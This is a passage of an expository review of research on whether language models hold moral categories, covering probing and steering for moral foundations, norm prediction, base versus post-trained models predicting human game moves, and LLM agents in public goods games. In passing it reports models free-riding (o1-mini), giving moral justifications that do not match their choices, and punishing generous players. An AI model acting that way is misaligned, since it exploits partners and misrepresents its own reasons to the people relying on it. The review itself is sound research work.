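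Even then, it would be risky to draw conclusions about pure predictors. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, so a person with a high psychopathy score may still have some concern for others. People with psychopathy also have a stake in how others behave, since others can cheat them, hurt them or lock them up. They have argued over shares and broken promises since childhood, so they are interacting agents even if they are bad partners. Some also differ from other people in attention and impulse control, which could lower their scores on moral tests for reasons unrelated to morality. A pure predictor has no stake in any of this and has never dealt with a partner, but it may have been trained on far more accounts by victims than any person could read.

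## Language models trained only to predict text: the moral distinctions found inside them

Base language models are pure predictors trained on text that includes many accounts of cruelty and betrayal. They are hard to question because they continue a text instead of answering it, so they may follow a moral question with more questions. Researchers have therefore looked for moral distinctions in their internal activity.

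### From scenes to a direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. One of the smaller models discussed below uses 2,048 numbers. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each text corresponds to a point in a space with that many dimensions. Finding a direction for "care" in this space takes four steps.

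1. Give the model many short scenes in which someone gets hurt, record its activations at the last word of each, and average them.
2. Do the same for another class of scene, such as breaches of etiquette.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a direction that runs from etiquette towards harm.
4. Give the model a new text and measure how far its activations lie along that direction.

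Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged 5 and 1 for the harmful scenes and 2 and 5 for the breaches of etiquette. Subtracting the etiquette averages from the harm averages gives 3 and −4, or 0.6 and −0.8 when scaled to length 1. A new post with activations of 4 and 1 scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, while a post with activations of 3 and 4 scores −1.4, so the first post lies further towards harm.

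Reading information from activations in this way is called probing. Researchers can also train a linear probe, a classifier that learns which weighted sum of the activations best separates the two classes, and use its weights as the direction. In steering, researchers add some of the direction to the activations while the model is running. Adding two units of the direction to the second post's activations would raise its score from −1.4 to 0.6, and researchers can then check whether the model's output changes.

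Probes pick up any consistent difference between two sets of scenes, including differences in length or tone. They also show only that the activations contain a distinction, which the model may not use.

### Five foundations in fourteen models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the categories of moral foundations theory in 14 language models. The theory holds that human morality rests on several partly separate concerns. They studied care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (which covers purity and disgust). The models were seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and a post-trained version of each.

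The researchers started from published one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. A language model wrote more scenes until each of the five moral foundations had about 200, and human experts checked them. A sixth set, in which someone breaks a social convention, was the control. Subtracting the control scenes' average from each foundation's average gives a direction from the merely unconventional towards the immoral. The six sets had similar sentence lengths, and the moral scenes were not uniformly more negative in tone than the control scenes.

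The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral foundation. They gave the models only the text. If a model's loyalty direction captures something people recognise as loyalty, posts labelled "loyalty" should score higher along it than comparison posts.

The directions separated posts about each of the five moral foundations from comparison posts in all seven base models, but the separation was often small. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, with medians of 0.24 for loyalty, the weakest foundation, and 0.39 for authority, the strongest. The typical base model's loyalty direction scores a random loyalty post above a random comparison post about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

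Even these figures are too high, because Yu and colleagues report the layer with the greatest separation for each combination, and they chose that layer using the same posts they used to measure it. They considered only layers where the direction pointed the right way, and in the smaller Llama base model it pointed the wrong way at a third of layers on average. It would have been fairer to choose the layer with half of the posts and measure separation with the other half. But learning directions from one-sentence scenes and reading them off at the last word of a Reddit post is a crude way to measure these distinctions, so the models may well represent them better than the scores suggest.

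Each foundation could be separated from the comparison posts, but the foundations were much harder to separate from one another. The directions for loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. This matters because fairness and betrayal are the categories that people are supposed to need to live together. The theory's versions of these categories also differ from those in the games discussed earlier. Its fairness includes both cheating and unjust treatment, and its loyalty mainly concerns allegiance to a group or country, so a model could have directions for both and still lack a category for a partner who defects.

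Post-training changed separations that the base models already had. Care became more distinct by 0.35 standard deviations in the smaller Llama model, and sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral, while all five foundations became less distinct in the smallest Qwen model. The decreases are less convincing than the increases, because Yu and colleagues compared each base model with its post-trained version at the layer that was best for the base model. The Llama models also became more consistent, as the share of layers where the directions pointed the wrong way fell from 33% to 4% in the smaller model and from 25% to 3% in the larger.

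### Related directions, but not the predicted groups

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026) compared moral sentences with more closely matched neutral ones, similar in length, structure and topic. It used 40 pairs for each of six foundations (the same five plus liberty). Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe for each foundation on three OLMo base models, made by the research institute Ai2.

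The probes classified new sentences almost perfectly, but the test had only 16 sentences per foundation. They did nearly as well at the first layer, where the model has done little to combine words into larger meanings. Vocabulary alone may therefore be enough to distinguish the foundations, even though the study screened the sentences for obvious keywords.

The similarity between the directions is more informative. It is measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, while six non-moral distinctions, such as tense, topic and sentiment, averaged 0.013 when tested in the same way. The moral foundations are thus distinct but have something in common. That could be morality or the emotional charge that moral sentences tend to carry, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control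 that could distinguish these explanations.

Reblitz-Richardson also probed one model at 37 points early in its training. Before training, the probes were right 51% of the time, which is chance level. After 5,000 steps of training to predict text, they were right 97% of the time, and the average cosine had risen from 0.06 to 0.34. This is the most direct evidence that prediction by itself can produce these distinctions, since that training was the only thing that had changed the model.

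The directions depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. When Reblitz-Richardson derived them again from 30 published scenes, the old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations within the original set, derived by the same method, averaged about 0.41. Five scenes per foundation give a noisy estimate, and sharing neutral sentences makes directions within a set look more alike. Even so, if a fairness direction is closer to the loyalty direction from the same sentences than to the fairness direction from other sentences, it is weak evidence of a general category of fairness.

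Moral foundations theory predicts that six foundations fall into two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into communities. Neither study found this grouping. Reblitz-Richardson's statistical test could not have confirmed it, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten. But the predicted split never ranked above fourth of the ten. Both studies found loyalty close to authority. Reblitz-Richardson also often found care and sanctity together, whereas Yu and colleagues found them well apart.

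Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the structure reflects the statistics of the training text, such as which moral subjects people write about in similar ways. A pure predictor might well organise its knowledge this way, but the study did not measure anything in that text, so the conclusion is an interpretation.

Some of Yu and colleagues' other results fit this interpretation. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many narrower features, and examined which texts activated the features closest to each moral direction. One care feature responded to graphic descriptions of suffering. But a fairness feature responded to discussions of the strength of evidence from medical studies, and authority features responded to company hierarchies and to job titles containing the word "assistant". Features like these track what a text is about, and a text can be about authority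 without anyone in it defying or abusing authority.

Reblitz-Richardson also used an algorithm to group the moral sentences by their activations alone. The groups barely matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A researcher can find the distinctions by training a probe, but they are not the main way these sentences differ inside the model.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

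We can also judge models by how well they predict what people will say about an act. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Four chat models then estimated the average rating for every scenario.

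| Model | Average error, in points | Participants whose own ratings were further from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The results are impressive, but the comparison favours the models because they had to predict the average rating, while the participants gave their own opinions. Suppose five people rate an act 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Their ratings differ from the mean of 7 by an average of 1.2 points. Someone who guesses 7 beats four of them, but all five might also have guessed 7 if asked what others would say. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differ and argue that people who rate appropriateness are already estimating a shared standard. That is probably partly true, but only a test that gives people and models the same task could show how much of the models' lead would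 remain.

Strimling and colleagues also attribute the models' accuracy to statistical learning from language alone. But all four models had been through post-training, so the study cannot separate what they learned by prediction from what they learned from raters. Most of the scenarios also concern manners, such as not belching at a job interview, so accuracy on them is little evidence of whether a model understands cheating.

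The models tended to make the same mistakes. People rated reading in church 6.4 on average, probably because they thought of hymns and scripture, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7. Perhaps people who write about church rarely mention that everyone is reading, so a predictor would learn only the general rule that people should pay attention during a service.

Language models are much less reliable on norms outside the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared GPT-5 and three newer models with surveys of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated differences between societies at less than half their real size. They were also poor at predicting which societies would be more accepting of a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and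 0.33. Asking in the local language helped only a little.

The models did considerably better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences when the behaviour is vulgar. If so, the models have the same problem as the response predictor in the fishing village, which could learn only the reactions that someone had recorded.

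*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found a weakness more directly related to morality: models predicted what people do more accurately than what people think one *ought* to do. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.69 for behaviour and 0.62 for norms among people with close ties, and 0.56 and 0.46 among people with weak ties. The paper infers that models are better at extracting regularities in behaviour than at representing the expectations behind them. Learning to predict text would produce this gap if it taught models habits better than norms, but opinions about what people ought to do may simply be harder to predict.

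### The facsimile problem

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which means giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of morally relevant considerations. They argue that current tests measure only performance, so correct predictions may not show competence. A model's training data may include the standard test questions along with people's comments on the answers, so the model could merely imitate moral reasoning.

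Later papers describe this facsimile problem differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) argues that nothing guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to express. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) emphasises that the model may have no stable commitments. These versions of the problem call for different evidence. For example, a new question can rule out a memorised answer, but a model could reason well about that question and still argue the opposite later.

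Haas and colleagues propose testing models on unfamiliar cases and varying the details. The UAB Reporter (2026), published by one co-author's university, gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but not if the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model should change its answer because of the party, but not because the lie was told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Models can also be brittle. Researchers got opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they asked for a short reply or offered multiple-choice options.

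*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found signs that 13 models were imitating moral reasoning. Whatever the dilemma, they nearly always justified their choices in the language that psychologists associate with the most advanced stages of moral development, which few people use consistently. In some models, the justifications did not match the choices. The study calls this pattern moral ventriloquism and attributes it to post-training, though it reports only correlational evidence for that cause. If that is right, some of the apparent moral maturity of assistants is a way of speaking they learned because raters rewarded it.

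*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) takes a more favourable view, arguing that recent papers have overstated the evidence that models are poor at identifying relevant facts, weighing considerations and recommending reasonable actions. But it sets aside the philosophical question of how performance relates to genuine competence, so Haas and colleagues could accept its conclusion and maintain their objection.

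### How far steering answers the objection

Steering seems to answer this objection, because it shows that a model's answers depend on something inside it. Yu and colleagues added and subtracted each foundation's direction and had the models fill in a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 model-foundation pairs, adding the direction raised the score for that foundation and subtracting it lowered the score, almost linearly. The models' performance on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

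Some of the effects were very small. The researchers limited steering to 20% of the normal size of the activations. At that limit, the slopes they report for the smaller Llama model imply a change of about 0.08 points on a five-point scale for the base version and 0.28 for the post-trained one. For Mistral, the changes are 0.03 for the base version and 0.52 for the post-trained one. In the Qwen models, however, the base versions responded more strongly than the post-trained ones.

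It is also unclear what the steering changed. Yu and colleagues scored each direction on questions about its own foundation, so a direction that merely made the model agree with more statements might have passed. In a second experiment, which partly addresses this problem, they steered from authority towards care and measured the effect on a different questionnaire about values, corrected for a general tendency to agree. The answers moved as predicted in 76% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. But the six outcomes overlap, since two are averages that include some of the others. Results also varied greatly between models, and the base version of Mistral moved the wrong way on every outcome.

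If better controls confirmed these effects, they would show that the model's moral words correspond to some structure inside it. But a good imitator needs such structure too, even if it has no moral commitments of its own. A predictor trained on novels has to write dialogue for characters with very different values, so it benefits from tracking how much each one cares about suffering or obedience. Adding the care direction may make the model write like someone who cares more, just as another direction might make it write more formally. If anything, the fact that a small push easily changes the model's stated values suggests that it has no very stable commitments.

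Steering would be better evidence of competence if researchers combined it with the surprise-party example. They could first check whether the model's care or fairness score for a lie changes when a party is the reason for it and stays the same when only the day changes. Then they could remove the care or fairness direction and check whether the model's judgments stop depending on the party while it can still identify who lied to whom. Reblitz-Richardson took a small step towards this by removing foundation directions from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Removing a direction mainly affected how the model continued texts about that foundation. But the experiment did not compare this with removing random directions, and Reblitz-Richardson treats the result as preliminary.

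### Judging the predictors by the four tests

Base models sort familiar moral cases well when the sentences are neat, but less well when the text comes from Reddit. It is unclear how much of this gap is due to the models, because the people who labelled the posts had to judge where the boundaries between moral foundations lie. These judgments are difficult, and the coders in Curry and colleagues' study could barely agree on fairness at first. Yu and colleagues kept only high-confidence labels, which helps, but scoring the models fairly would still require comparing them with people who labelled the same posts independently.

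The directions also extend at least partly to new material. Reblitz-Richardson's study trained probes on short statements and then applied them to stories about moral dilemmas, where they ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart more than 90% of the time. They were much worse at classifying a single text as moral or not, because the cut-off learned from short statements no longer fitted. In both studies, though, the new material differed mainly in wording and genre. McDowell's argument concerns acts that fall under "cruel" without resembling earlier examples, such as the forgotten invitation, and these experiments do not isolate such cases.

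Yu and colleagues' control is the right idea for distinguishing moral breaches from breaches of convention, because it makes convention the starting point of every direction. Their Reddit test is less clear. They describe the comparison posts as social-norm posts in one place and as non-moral posts in another. If the posts simply have no moral content, a model could tell them apart from moral posts without distinguishing morality from convention. A better test, adapted from a task psychologists use with children, would give a base model one story in which a teacher permits hitting and another in which the teacher permits talking in class, then measure which act still scores as wrong.

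A base model's questionnaire answers are weak evidence that it would use moral distinctions when acting with a partner. To test this, researchers would have to let its predictions choose moves in a game where the right response to a partner's defection depends on whether it was accidental or deliberate. If removing the loyalty direction made the model treat both kinds of defection alike, that would be far better evidence that it uses a category of betrayal.

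## Predicting people in repeated games: models before and after post-training

It makes sense to check whether a base model can predict people's moves in a game before using its predictions to choose moves. In 2026, Eilam Shapira, Moshe Tennenholtz and Roi Reichart gave language models records of games people had played and compared the models' predictions with what each person did next. They tested 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer.

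Predicting that a player will never deal with her partner again is different from saying she would be right not to. A base model learns from text full of bluffs, grudges and revenge, which people record whether or not they approve. In post-training, raters mostly reward answers they endorse. Post-training could therefore make a model better at judging what people ought to do but worse at predicting what they will do.

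### Ten thousand decisions

The records contain 10,050 human decisions from four families of games. In the bargaining games, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that may lose value with each round of delay. In the persuasion games, a seller recommends a product and the buyer decides whether to believe the recommendation. In the negotiation games, the players negotiate a price. The fourth family consists of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, each repeated for ten rounds. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. The records of these two games come from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025).

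For each decision, the researchers wrote out the game so far, stopped just before the person's choice, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Suppose a model assigns 54% to "accept", 36% to "reject" and 10% to everything else. Ignoring the 10%, the probability of acceptance is 54/90, or 60%. A model's score is the correlation between these probabilities and people's actual choices, and the model with the higher score wins the comparison.

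Within each family of games, Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair of models if either model gave, on average, less than 80% of its probability to words that were valid decisions. They also dropped a pair if both models' correlations were below 0.3, because comparing two poor predictors is not very informative. These filters removed 245 of the 480 comparisons.

| Games | Base–post-trained wins, filtered | Base–post-trained wins, unfiltered |
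|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75–4 | 100–20 |
| Persuasion | 32–4 | 87–33 |
| Negotiation | 25–1 | 94–26 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81–13 | 99–21 |
| All | 213–22 | 380–100 |

Much of the headline ratio of nearly ten to one comes from the filters, and without them it is just under four to one. Base models still won more often under every combination of thresholds that the researchers tried, although their lead in persuasion was only 40 to 28 with some looser filters. The comparisons are also not fully independent, because Qwen models make up 32 of the 120 pairs, a few post-trained models appear in two pairs, and all the models predicted the same people.

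In bargaining, the predictions of the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions. The post-trained version had a correlation of −0.27, so it tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people refused than when they accepted. The typical gap between base and post-trained versions in bargaining grew from 0.22 among the smallest models to 0.36 among the largest. Even the best base models reached a correlation of only about 0.5 in the repeated matrix games, which leaves about three quarters of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

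The wording of the prompt could have favoured the base models, so the researchers tried 14 versions in bargaining and negotiation. In some, they told the model to predict what a participant had decided, or to observe from outside. In others, they described a player who was selfish, emotional or concerned with fairness. Four versions produced too few usable pairs, mainly because base models stopped giving valid decisions without a structured format to complete. In the other ten, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

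Another worry is that people in the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games were playing against language models without being told. In the repeated matrix games, players knew that their partner might be artificial. People may treat machines differently from other people, though perhaps not by much at first. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) found that people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma initially cooperated with a chatbot about as much as people in an earlier experiment had cooperated with each other.

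### First moves, single games and lotteries

The result reversed in games that people played only once, where there was no history. Shapira and colleagues tested 71 pairs of models on 2,416 of these games, and the post-trained model predicted better in 57 pairs, or about 4.1 to 1. It won more often in all 12 types of game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In choices between lotteries, where there is no other player, post-trained models won 62 to 28, or 2.2 to 1.

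The same thing happened within the repeated games. The table shows how the comparisons came out in the first round and afterwards.

| Games | Base–post-trained wins, round 1 | Base–post-trained wins, later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Persuasion | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Negotiation | 33–39 | 56–1 |

Only the first-round result in bargaining is too lopsided to attribute to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the researchers grouped the rounds, post-trained models won 20 to 12 in the first three rounds, which could also be chance. They lost 93 to 23 in the next four.

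Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a normative bias, which pulls their predictions towards behaviour that raters approve of or textbooks recommend. This bias makes predictions more accurate when people behave roughly as the textbook says, but less accurate when they reciprocate, retaliate or adapt to what has happened so far. The researchers also argue that post-training cannot simply have damaged the models' knowledge, because damaged models would do worse everywhere.

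As evidence of the bias, they compared predictions for the one-shot games with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, compared with an average of 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models. This supports the textbook half of the account, but it does not clearly support the half about approval. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, which raters are unlikely to admire. An account that allows a pull towards either cooperation or defection can explain too much unless someone separately measures what raters approve of.

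The reversal is also less secure than the main result. The appendix gives each model's correlation with people's choices in the one-shot games, and none reaches 0.2. Such low correlations are hard to reconcile with a clear advantage for either base or post-trained models, and no pair with these scores would pass the 0.3 filter. The lottery result also depends on which models are compared. In all five Qwen pairs with at least 32 billion parameters, the base model predicted lottery choices better. In many of the pairs where the post-trained model did better, the base model did poorly on the task, so post-training may have helped partly by teaching models to follow the question.

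### A betrayal in round four

An invented game can show how a normative bias might affect predictions. Two people, a player and a partner, play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that Akata and colleagues used. Each gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Both cooperate for three rounds. In round 4 the partner defects, leaving the player with 24 points and the partner with 34. The player defects in round 5, while the partner goes back to cooperating, and in round 6 the player cooperates again.

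This is plausible behaviour. According to *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), people's strategies in games that favour cooperation often resemble tit-for-tat or grim trigger (never cooperating again after a defection). The percentages below are made up to illustrate the argument. They represent three predictors' estimates of the chance that the player will cooperate.

| Round | Partner's last move | Player's choice | Follows the history | Adds a fixed bonus for cooperating | Expects good conduct |
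|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Cooperate | 70% | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 80% | 97% | 80% |
| 3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 80% | 97% | 80% |
| 4 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 80% | 97% | 80% |
| 5 | Defect | Defect | 20% | 65% | 80% |
| 6 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 60% | 92% | 80% |

The first predictor is meant to resemble a base model that has learned how people react to betrayal. The third predicts that a decent person will keep cooperating, so it misses the retaliation. A predictor that had learned textbook game theory might predict a 10% chance of cooperation in every round, because defecting always gives a higher payoff in a game with a known end. It would also miss the retaliation, because it predicted little cooperation even before the betrayal.

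The middle predictor applies a formula that Shapira and colleagues use to explain the bias. In theory, post-training that rewards a model while keeping it close to its base version multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*r*/*β*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and *β* sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its base version. If cooperating earns 2 more units of reward than defecting and *β* is 1, the weight on cooperating grows by a factor of about 7.4 relative to defecting. After the betrayal, the probability of cooperating rises from 20% to 1.48/(1.48 + 0.8), or 65%.

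This predictor now expects forgiveness where the first expected revenge, but it would score higher by the researchers' measure. Its estimates have a correlation of 0.99 with the player's choices, compared with 0.94 for the first, because it still expects less cooperation after the betrayal than before. A general preference for niceness therefore cannot explain why post-trained models did so badly in the repeated games. Post-training must have changed how their predictions depend on the history of play. It could do so if raters especially approve of forgiveness after a betrayal, but nobody has shown that they do.

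### Does the result hold elsewhere?

The closest thing to a replication is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026). They measured how much probability models assigned to each person's actual responses in Psych-201, their dataset of transcripts from behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants. Post-trained models did worse than their base versions in almost every direct comparison, and the gap was larger in newer Qwen models. But the average differences were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of post-training.

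Binz and colleagues found some loss in every domain, including risky choice, and report no reversal like the one for lotteries. The two results may not conflict, because their transcripts include a participant's earlier choices, which the model can use even when the lotteries are unrelated. Binz and colleagues also put repeated and one-shot games in a single category, which could hide a reversal between them. Their matrix-game data are not independent of Shapira's, since Psych-201 includes both the repeated games from Akata's experiment and the study that supplied the one-shot games.

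The largest losses were in reasoning and in tasks about language, which suggests that reciprocity is only part of what post-training obscures. In the same study, Centaur, a model further trained on people's choices in experiments, predicted behaviour better than its base version, even in new tasks. Whether later training helps therefore depends on its target, which for Centaur is still prediction.

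A rival explanation is that post-training helps less when people disagree more. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 pairs of models on single questions from 20 datasets, with no interaction. Post-training helped a great deal when most people gave the same answer, but the benefit shrank as answers became more varied and disappeared when disagreement reached the equivalent of a 76–24 split on a yes-or-no question. Perhaps most people open a game in similar ways and then diverge after a betrayal, as some retaliate and others forgive. In that case, the change after the first round would be due to disagreement. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare decisions with and without a history, choosing ones on which people disagree to the same degree.

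Disagreement cannot easily explain all of the results. A model that had only become too confident in the most common response would usually still rank decisions in roughly the right order, but many post-trained models' predictions were negatively correlated with people's decisions in bargaining.

Hu and colleagues also give a reason to doubt how Shapira's team read the models' predictions. They found that post-trained models predict people much better when asked to state percentages in words than when researchers read the probabilities of the next word. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, drew a similar distinction using 59 survey questions about economics and three pairs of base and post-trained models. When the models answered as members of the public, the base models' answers were closer to the real distribution. When asked to estimate that distribution,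 the post-trained models were generally more accurate, though the two smallest models were about equally accurate.

A post-trained model may therefore have learned that people retaliate without giving retaliation much probability as the next word. Shapira's prompts included an instruction to predict a participant's decision. This didn't close the gap, but the model still had to answer with a single decision. Nobody in these studies asked the models what percentage of players would retaliate after a particular history.

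Base models also predict conversation better than post-trained models do. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) found this in human dialogue and in people's messages to chatbots. Its best results came from using a base model to generate several replies and a post-trained model to pick the one that fitted best. *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated people made from post-trained models as too agreeable.

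### Predicting retaliation and judging it

These results favour pure predictors, since learning from text was enough to capture some of how players respond to each other in repeated games. They don't count against interacting agents, because none were tested. The post-trained models don't qualify, since post-training mostly rewards approved answers and finished tasks, not dealings with a partner. An agent trained on the payoffs of repeated games might well learn to expect retaliation, because retaliation would have lowered its own payoffs.

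A predictor can also anticipate retaliation without having a category of betrayal. In the invented game, it could do well by expecting the player to copy the partner's last move, without distinguishing betrayal from retaliation or a mistake. Even a predictor that distinguished them perfectly would only be describing how people react. People sometimes take revenge on someone who made an honest mistake, and a good forecaster should expect that without treating the revenge as deserved.

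Post-training does not necessarily make a model a better judge. What raters approve of can also differ from what a partner deserves, if raters prefer forgiveness even when a player has every right to stop cooperating. A model trained to please them could then lose the distinction between a partner who made a mistake and one who cheats whenever it is advantageous.

Researchers could test both kinds of model on that difference. Akata and colleagues cite an experiment in which people forgave defections more readily after learning that other players sometimes make mistakes. Researchers could show a model the same game with and without that information, and each time ask it to predict the next move and whether retaliation would be fair. They could then compare its fairness answers with the judgements of people who had watched the game but had nothing to gain from it. A model that predicted less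 retaliation when told about mistakes, but called it equally fair in both cases, would have learned how people react to excuses without learning that an excuse can make retaliation less fair.

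## Language models in social dilemmas, and what training on payoffs does to them

A model that can predict when a player will retaliate might still behave differently when it plays the game itself. If it cooperates, it could have learned to do so in three ways. It may be producing text like its training data, in which people often share and keep their word. It may have learned in training that cooperating with certain partners brings more reward. Or its designers may have rewarded it for acting morally, regardless of its payoff in the game. Only the second would support the idea that agents acquire moral categories by interacting with others, but most published experiments test chat models that haven't been trained on games with partners.

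### What a free-rider gains

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested seven such models in a public goods game. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pool. The pool was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the members, whether or not they had contributed.

Before contributing, each agent chose one of two groups, each with its own pool. In only one of the groups, members also received tokens for rewarding and punishing one another once they had seen everyone's contribution. Each token spent on a reward added one token to another member's earnings, and each token spent on a punishment removed three.

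If all seven join the second group and contribute everything, the pool of 140 tokens becomes 224, and each agent gets 32. If one agent keeps its 20 tokens, the pool of 120 becomes 192, and each share falls to about 27.4. The free-rider ends up with about 47.4 tokens, 15.4 more than it would have earned by contributing, while each of the others loses about 4.6.

If each of the other six uses one punishment token on the free-rider, it loses 18 and ends with 29.4, less than the 32 it would have had by contributing. If only five punish, it loses 15 and is still slightly better off than if it had contributed. Each contributor would prefer that the others do the punishing, so the group faces the same second-order free-rider problem that the foraging agents would have faced without their bonus.

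Rewards could also make contributing worthwhile. Two tokens from each of the other six agents would add only 12, less than the 15.4 an agent gains by free-riding, but three from each would add 18. If all seven contributed and rewarded one another at that rate, each would spend 18 tokens and receive 18. They would have to give these rewards every round, whereas a threat of punishment uses no tokens as long as everyone contributes.

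### Rewarding where people punish

The table compares the models with people who played a version of this game in 2006. A free-rider here is an agent that contributes five tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 0% |
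| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 69% |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Cooperation among o1-mini agents collapsed over the 15 rounds. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about the same amount whatever happened. The other two swung between cooperating and defecting, though the researchers could afford only one run of each.

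People punished about five times for every three times they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understand deterrence. The ratio can't settle this, because a group can also enforce a norm by rewarding only contributors, and the ratio doesn't show who received the rewards.

In one explanation, Llama said that contributing everything would increase the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. But an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so it loses by contributing unless its example changes what others do. By contrast, o1-mini correctly noted that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The two models may therefore behave differently partly because Llama miscalculated its payoff, and a model that contributes for that reason isn't resisting a temptation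 to keep its tokens.

Reasoning models learn largely from rewards for solving problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, not from interacting with partners. So o1-mini's free-riding is not evidence against the idea that agents can learn moral categories through interaction.

### More recent models and better institutions

The gap between reasoning models and other models may since have closed. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four social dilemmas. When the models played each game only once, all six always defected, with or without reasoning. But the instructions gave the models selfish goals, so their defection is partly a result of following instructions.

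The same models cooperated much more when the researchers changed the rules, most of all when players could sign contracts. Suppose each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and when only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The players then sign a contract that anyone who defects on a cooperator must give that player 2 points. Defecting on a cooperator yields 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the partner does, and a player can work this out without any notion of betrayal.

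Letting players delegate their decisions to a trusted mediator also worked well. Repetition was far less effective when partners kept changing, even if players could look up a new partner's record. The models justified most of their choices at least partly by self-interest. They understood how an institution had changed their incentives, which is useful but different from classifying partners as faithful or treacherous.

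Punishment by other players has been less reliable. In human experiments, adding a punishment stage to a public goods game raises contributions in the final round by roughly twelve tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no gain among model agents of any size, and high contributors attracted more punishment. An agent that punishes the most generous members does not make the moral distinction that gives sanctions their purpose.

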